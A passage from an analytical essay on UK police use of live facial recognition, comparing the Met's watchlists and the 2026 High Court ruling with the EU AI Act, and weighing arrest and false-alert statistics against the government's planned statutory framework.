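Most of the failures would be easy to fix. Parliament could pass a law, a judge could give authorisation instead of the superintendent, and staff could write a broader assessment. The watchlist would be harder to fix. Chiswick had assured Dawn Butler that the Met chose types of crime, not individuals. Under the EU rule, that would count against the Met, because police must start with particular people and a reason to expect them at a particular place.

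The size of the list does not decide the matter, because the European Commission accepts that police could load the faces of a whole terrorist group if they knew it was planning an attack at a certain time and place. In Camden, Chiswick required only "some likelihood" that the people on the list would be in the area. A police lawyer might argue that each of the 8,000 was still a specific person with a photograph and a reason for being there. The football example goes against that argument, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

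The Met's deployment at the King's coronation that May came closer to the EU model. Police knew that certain "fixated individuals" would attend and might do harm, which could qualify as a specific and imminent threat. But Chiswick explained that once the Met had a reason to deploy, it could add people wanted on court warrants or for other offences to the watchlist. The coronation list held just over 10,000 images. In an EU country, a judge might have approved a search for the fixated individuals, but the rest of the list would have needed its own justification.

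### Britain as an outlier

Critics used the contrast to argue that Britain was too permissive. In February 2024 Karen Yeung, in *The use of live FRT by British police*, called the UK "an outlier amongst democratic states". She compared the EU's list of purposes and its independent approvals with the Met's watchlists. The Met said it looked for people wanted for serious crimes, but its own reports included arrests for drug possession and a traffic violation. A legal list of crimes would at least define "serious".

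The comparison weakens Chiswick's argument that a law for each technology would soon be out of date. The EU based its rule on what a system does, so the rule covers people identified by their voice or walk as well as by their face, and a new algorithm from NEC would not change how it applies. The comparison does not prove that the EU chose the right limits.

### The argument for incremental regulation

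Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, drew the opposite lesson from the same police record and thought the EU should learn from Britain. In his "incremental" approach, lawmakers start with existing law, sector by sector, and adjust it as evidence of actual harm appears. He argued that starting with the strictest rules could needlessly deprive the public of the benefits. He objected, for instance, that the EU's exceptions left out fraud and money laundering.

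In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Gikay (2023) called for national rules on watchlists and for limits on where, when and in what circumstances police scan, although Brunel University publicised his work under the heading *Existing laws are enough for live facial recognition in public places*. He also wanted judges to approve covert use in advance, except in urgent cases. The main difference from the EU is that he would put the rules in secondary legislation, which ministers can change more easily than an Act of Parliament, or even in local policies. Relying on local policies would let the Met go on writing its own rules.

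Gikay's evidence for the benefits consists mostly of arrests. He counted nine Met deployments between February 2020 and July 2022, which "presumably" led to nine arrests. The number of arrests is uncertain because the Met recorded "arrests/disposals" together, and a disposal need not be an arrest. His blog post also cited a report that the technology had helped South Wales Police make 450 arrests by 2018, although his article counted only 15 from the force's 13 deployments in 2017. He also cited the Met's identification of 149 suspected shop thieves in October 2023, but this used retrospective facial recognition, which the EU does not ban.

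None of these figures has a comparison group. Chiswick told MPs that the people arrested "would still be at large" without the technology, but some might have been caught anyway, and the officers around the van could have spent the day looking for wanted people in other ways. A fair test would compare similar places or days with and without the cameras, count the officers' hours, and follow the arrests through to charges and convictions. Yeung's argument that the technology was poor value has the same problem. She counted eight arrests from 144,366 faces scanned in 2022, or about one for every 18,000, but a scan costs very little, and the figure does not show what else the police could have achieved with the money.

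Gikay also argued that British police had used facial recognition for seven years without a wrongful arrest. He contrasted this with the United States, where police jailed Nijeer Parks, a Black man, for ten days after a false match. Such a record matters, but it leaves out wrongful stops, such as the 14 that Fussey and Murray counted in the Met's trials. Butler told the 2023 hearing that officers near Oxford Circus had stopped an innocent person the year before and carried out further checks, including biometric ones, even after seeing identification. Chiswick did not have the details of that stop.

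On bias, Gikay cited the National Physical Laboratory's finding that differences in recognition rates were not statistically significant, but his post did not mention the imbalance in false alerts at lower thresholds. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 71 per cent of people supported police use in public spaces if it helped to reduce crime, but the arrest figures do not measure its effect on crime.

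Gikay's best argument is that a ban stops anyone from finding out how the technology works in practice. But the British record shows that incremental regulation also needs somebody whose job is to collect the evidence. The Met deleted its watchlists without counting who was on them and had no baseline for its arrests. If nobody measures harm, lawmakers following Gikay's approach would have no reason to adjust the rules.

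### Whether the EU ban is strong enough

Other critics think the EU did too little. Gikay noted that 12 civil society organisations wrote to the EU's governments in 2022 to demand a complete ban. The final Act fell well short of one. Governments choose which exceptions to adopt, and police can begin an urgent search before any independent review. Deleting the data afterwards does not help someone officers have already stopped. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

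The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* warned that practice could vary considerably between countries, since each defines its own crimes and sentences. But it described the overlapping conditions as a deliberate way to keep police use rare. The Camden comparison supports that view. Even if a government adopted every exception in the Act, its police would still have no right to scan a high street for thousands of people chosen by type of crime.

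The objection has more force against what the ban leaves out, because police who may not scan a crowd live can record it and search the recording later. In an example from the European Commission, officers compare footage from a city's cameras with photographs on social media to identify the organiser of a protest held without the required notice. The AI Act does not ban this, though the Commission doubts that it would satisfy data protection law and cites a 2023 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found similar use by Russia disproportionate. The Act has its own safeguards for retrospective searches, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

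Enforcement is also untested. A year after the Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

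## 2025 to 2026: the regulator's challenge, the High Court and the planned statute

Labour's decision to leave most AI to existing regulators did not settle what to do about facial recognition. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that police and shops were expanding their use of it in a "legislative void", as City AM's *AI watchdog slams government over facial recognition rollout* reported. According to Computer Weekly's *UK biometric surveillance exists in 'legal grey area'*, the institute considered police use of live facial recognition the most closely governed use of biometrics in the country, but still found the legal framework insufficient. Fingerprint payments in schools, cameras used to spot shoplifters in supermarkets and software said to read emotions had even weaker oversight.

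"Void" is an exaggeration, because data protection, human rights and equality law all applied, and the Court of Appeal had accepted in Bridges that a force's own policies could count as law if they were precise enough. The institute made a stronger point when it said that nobody had a formal incentive to monitor whether forces followed the guidance. Nuala Polo, its UK policy lead, said that police claims to be acting lawfully were "almost impossible to assess outside of retrospective court cases", the next of which came from London.

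### The EHRC's intervention

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. The system had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court.

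In August 2025 the EHRC, the equality and human rights regulator, obtained permission to intervene. The Independent reported in *Met Police's live facial recognition policy is 'unlawful', watchdog warns* that the EHRC considered the policy "unlawful" because it was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. In reaching that view, an existing regulator had done roughly what the AI White Paper expected of it. The Met disagreed and carried on, so a court had to decide.

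The EHRC accepted that LFR could be valuable. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police use of facial recognition technology must comply with human rights*, the EHRC argued that police had used the technology more often and with larger watchlists since Bridges, so even a low error rate could produce many false identifications. It also pointed out that Black men triggered more alerts than their share of London's population would suggest.

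Because most alerts are correct, that last comparison mainly reflects whom the Met puts on its watchlists and where it sends the cameras. Those choices may also be unfair, but better software would not change them. The Met replied that the courts had confirmed its common law powers, and that the National Physical Laboratory's research had helped it set up the software "in a way that avoids discrimination".

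### Three million faces and about ten mistakes

The Met's cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year, according to its annual report for 2025. Big Brother Watch (2025) highlighted the report's figure that 80 per cent of the innocent people wrongly flagged were Black. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley said there were 12 false alerts in 2025. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but the 80 per cent probably represents about eight people out of a total of ten wrongly flagged.

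Twelve false alerts in three million is one in 250,000. That is far better than the national requirement or the laboratory's estimate of one in 6,000, probably because the Met typically uses a threshold of 0.64 rather than 0.60. The figures therefore support the Met's claim that false alerts are rare.

The small number of false alerts does not refute the complaint about race. If three in ten of the people who passed the cameras were Black and errors fell on everyone equally, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 600 tries. The software may be worse at telling Black people apart, or the watchlists may contain so many Black people that most mistaken matches involve them. Nobody outside the Met can tell which without a racial breakdown of the watchlists.

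The Met answered that the laboratory had found the system balanced for ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses. But at a threshold of 0.64 the software falsely identified nobody in the laboratory's live test, and a test without errors can't show how errors divide between groups. The results from street deployments are now better evidence, though still limited.

Rowley added that none of the 12 false alerts had led to an arrest. Officers did not arrest Thompson either, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include his case.

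### The High Court's ruling

On 21 April 2026 two judges unanimously dismissed the claim. The press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) shows that the dispute had become narrow. The claimants challenged only the policy that the Met had adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. They argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition, and so failed the "in accordance with the law" test. They did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle or that the police had no power to use it.

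The policy allows LFR in three situations:

1. At crime hotspots and missing-person hotspots.
2. In protective security operations, such as those for major events or critical national infrastructure.
3. Where specific intelligence indicates that a person the police are looking for is likely to be at a particular place.

The third is fairly close to the EU's approach, and the claimants did not object to the second as such. Most of the argument was about crime hotspots. The claimants said this category opened large parts of London to the cameras, especially crowded places. They also said the Met could identify a hotspot partly from "operational experience", a phrase they argued might mean anything. The judges read it as the force's collective, evidence-based experience, applied alongside crime data and intelligence, and called this "a far cry" from one officer's hunch. They also accepted evidence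 that some quiet places qualified as hotspots while many busy ones did not.

The claimants argued that the power was arbitrary because of how much of London the police could scan. The judges held that a power's breadth did not decide the matter, because a power is arbitrary when officials can use it on a whim. The Met's policy had rules on who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, both of which were missing in Bridges. It also required senior approval and a proportionality assessment for every deployment, which had to cover any risk of deterring lawful protest. On this reasoning, the Met could scan many more people than it does now and still pass the test if it followed its own rules.

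The judges did not accept that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case. According to the law firm CMS's analysis, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, they contrasted the technology with bugging and DNA sampling, and declined to rule on what AI might add later.

| Question | What the High Court decided |
|---|---|
| Does the policy limit discretion enough to count as "law"? | Yes |
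| Does it take enough account of protest? | Yes |
| Do the police have the power to use LFR? | The claimants did not dispute it |
| Is the policy proportionate? | The claimants did not argue this |
| Did the Met comply with the public sector equality duty? | The claimants did not argue this |
| Does the risk of discrimination make the policy unlawful? | Not on the evidence in this case |
| Did reusing watchlists show that deployments were arbitrary? | No ruling, because the claimants had not properly pleaded it |

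The equality duty is the most surprising gap in the High Court challenge, since South Wales Police lost on it in 2020. According to CMS, the judges indicated that a discrimination challenge with proper evidence might succeed. The lack of a proportionality argument matters as much. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal weighed the benefits of LFR against a minor effect on one man, but nobody asked the High Court to weigh them against three million scans a year. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well LFR worked, because neither question was relevant to whether the policy was lawful. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, a critique of the judgment's scope and limitations, William Page counts the case as only the second major court challenge to police use of LFR in England and Wales.

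Rowley read the ruling more broadly. He said it showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning", and that the question was now why anyone would choose not to use LFR. The judges said they were not concerned with LFR's merits as a policing tool. They also examined a policy that the Met adopted eight years after it first deployed LFR, so the ruling is not evidence of how the system was designed at the start.

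Rowley was right about the legal result. Unless a higher court disagrees, a force can satisfy this part of human rights law with a detailed policy it writes itself. Critics who want limits on the scale of scanning now have to get them from Parliament.

### The Croydon pilot

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met tested static cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London. Staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers waited nearby. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, compared with Yeung's figure of one for every 18,000 faces in 2022. The total may count regular commuters many times.

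Ministers also cited the pilot's effect on crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said the Met had reported that overall crime in the area fell 10.5 per cent from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21 per cent.

Those figures do not show that the cameras caused the fall, because they compare Croydon only with itself a year earlier. Crime may have been falling in places without cameras too. Police tend to choose areas where crime has been unusually high, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one whatever the police do. Some offenders may have moved a few streets away. The pilot also put officers on the street to respond to alerts, and their presence alone may have deterred crime. To separate these effects, the Met would have to compare several years of figures for Croydon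 with those for similar town centres that had no cameras.

The arrests are firmer evidence. Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap, and one arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Across London, the Met counted more than 2,100 arrests from LFR between the start of 2024 and April 2026, and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. These figures partly answer the question MPs asked in 2023 about what happened after the arrests, but they do not show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway.

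### The government's plan

The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025, before the High Court ruled. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported Carlo as saying that a government that took the consultation seriously would halt police use of facial recognition until it ended. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), the Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks. The consultation closed in February 2026, and the response came on 4 November, nearly nine months later.

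The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) said ministers intended to create a statutory framework covering the police and other public bodies, with "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology. An express power would answer Fussey and Murray's objection about legal authority. The Home Office's news release also described the existing rules as "a vast patchwork system". Critics had said much the same while ministers were defending those rules.

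A new watchdog would take over and expand the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, which the current commissioner cannot do. The law would also require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, so forces would no longer have to infer that duty from Bridges. But the release left out details that the equality duty also leaves open, such as how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

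The government also promised a law to make clear that police use of facial recognition must be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that officers use it only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". If the final wording is that loose, it will restrict very little, because wanted people could be present almost anywhere in a city of nearly nine million. The "reasonable grounds" rule that the Court of Appeal suggested in Bridges would be stricter.

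The release's examples do not fit the test easily, either. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. The other 79 were under supervision, and nothing in the release indicates that they were wanted for anything. Checking on them may be a good use of the technology, but the law would have to specify whether it is permitted.

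### What the plan left open

Few people in the debate now opposed legislation, and the main disagreement was about how much the Act itself should specify. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) asked for a list of permitted purposes in law, as in the EU, and for independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* went further, calling for a ban in most cases. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter setting out what they considered the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). The November news release did not include a list of crimes or a requirement for a judge's approval.

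Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) proposed a layered law. An Act would set the general rules, main safeguards and oversight arrangements, and secondary legislation would add detailed rules for each technology. He also wanted higher levels of authorisation for higher-stakes uses, and a single place for complaints. The proposal is firmer than his earlier position, when he was willing to leave some limits to local policies. The government's combination of an Act and a code of practice resembles his proposal. This structure makes the law easier to update, but it also lets ministers later decide the matters that critics most want Parliament to settle.

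After the High Court's ruling, Rowley said that the Met already had strong safeguards, and urged the government and Parliament to enable technologies such as facial recognition rather than "over-regulate" them. If the Act only repeated the Met's 2024 policy, it would change little on London's streets, but it would prevent the Met from loosening the policy on its own and would bind other forces whose policies are worse. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had seen differences in practice between forces at recent deployments.

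Webster welcomed the plan but listed what it lacked in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026). He wanted to know which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, how necessity and proportionality would be measured, and who would decide whether a particular technology worked and was acceptable. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money. This matters because a watchdog that can't afford inspections will seldom have the evidence to ask for an injunction.

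Page (2026) argued in *Two cameras two rules* that the law must also cover private bodies, since shops and police both use LFR in public places. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that rules for the police alone could encourage forces to pass some of their work to companies with fewer obligations. The government promised a separate legal code for businesses, and Webster asked how anyone would enforce it.

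### Expansion before the bill

Big Brother Watch had urged the Met to stop using LFR until Parliament legislated, but the Met expanded its use. In June 2026, as the force announced static cameras for the West End, Rowley said that policing would fail unless the police could use technology to "keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that the Oxford Street cameras were due in December, in time for Christmas shoppers. The government spent £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans available to forces in England and Wales.

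In November the Met also began a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' phones, Privacy International (2026) reported. The app compares each picture an officer takes with about one million custody photographs. Officers must give a reason but do not need the person's consent, according to *Facial recognition* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software.

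The app affects far fewer people than a camera on a lamppost because it does not scan a crowd. But an officer chooses whom to photograph, which raises the old arguments about stop and search. The database is also about 100 times the size of a typical LFR watchlist, which gives the software more chances to match the wrong person. The High Court's ruling gives the Met little legal support for using the app, because the judges examined only its policy on live facial recognition.

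The government planned to put the new framework in a Police Reform Bill, which it had yet to introduce when Webster made his statement on 17 November. Eight days later the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee asked what governance would keep police use proportionate and maintain public confidence, and gave witnesses until 3 February 2027 to reply (*New inquiry*, 2026).
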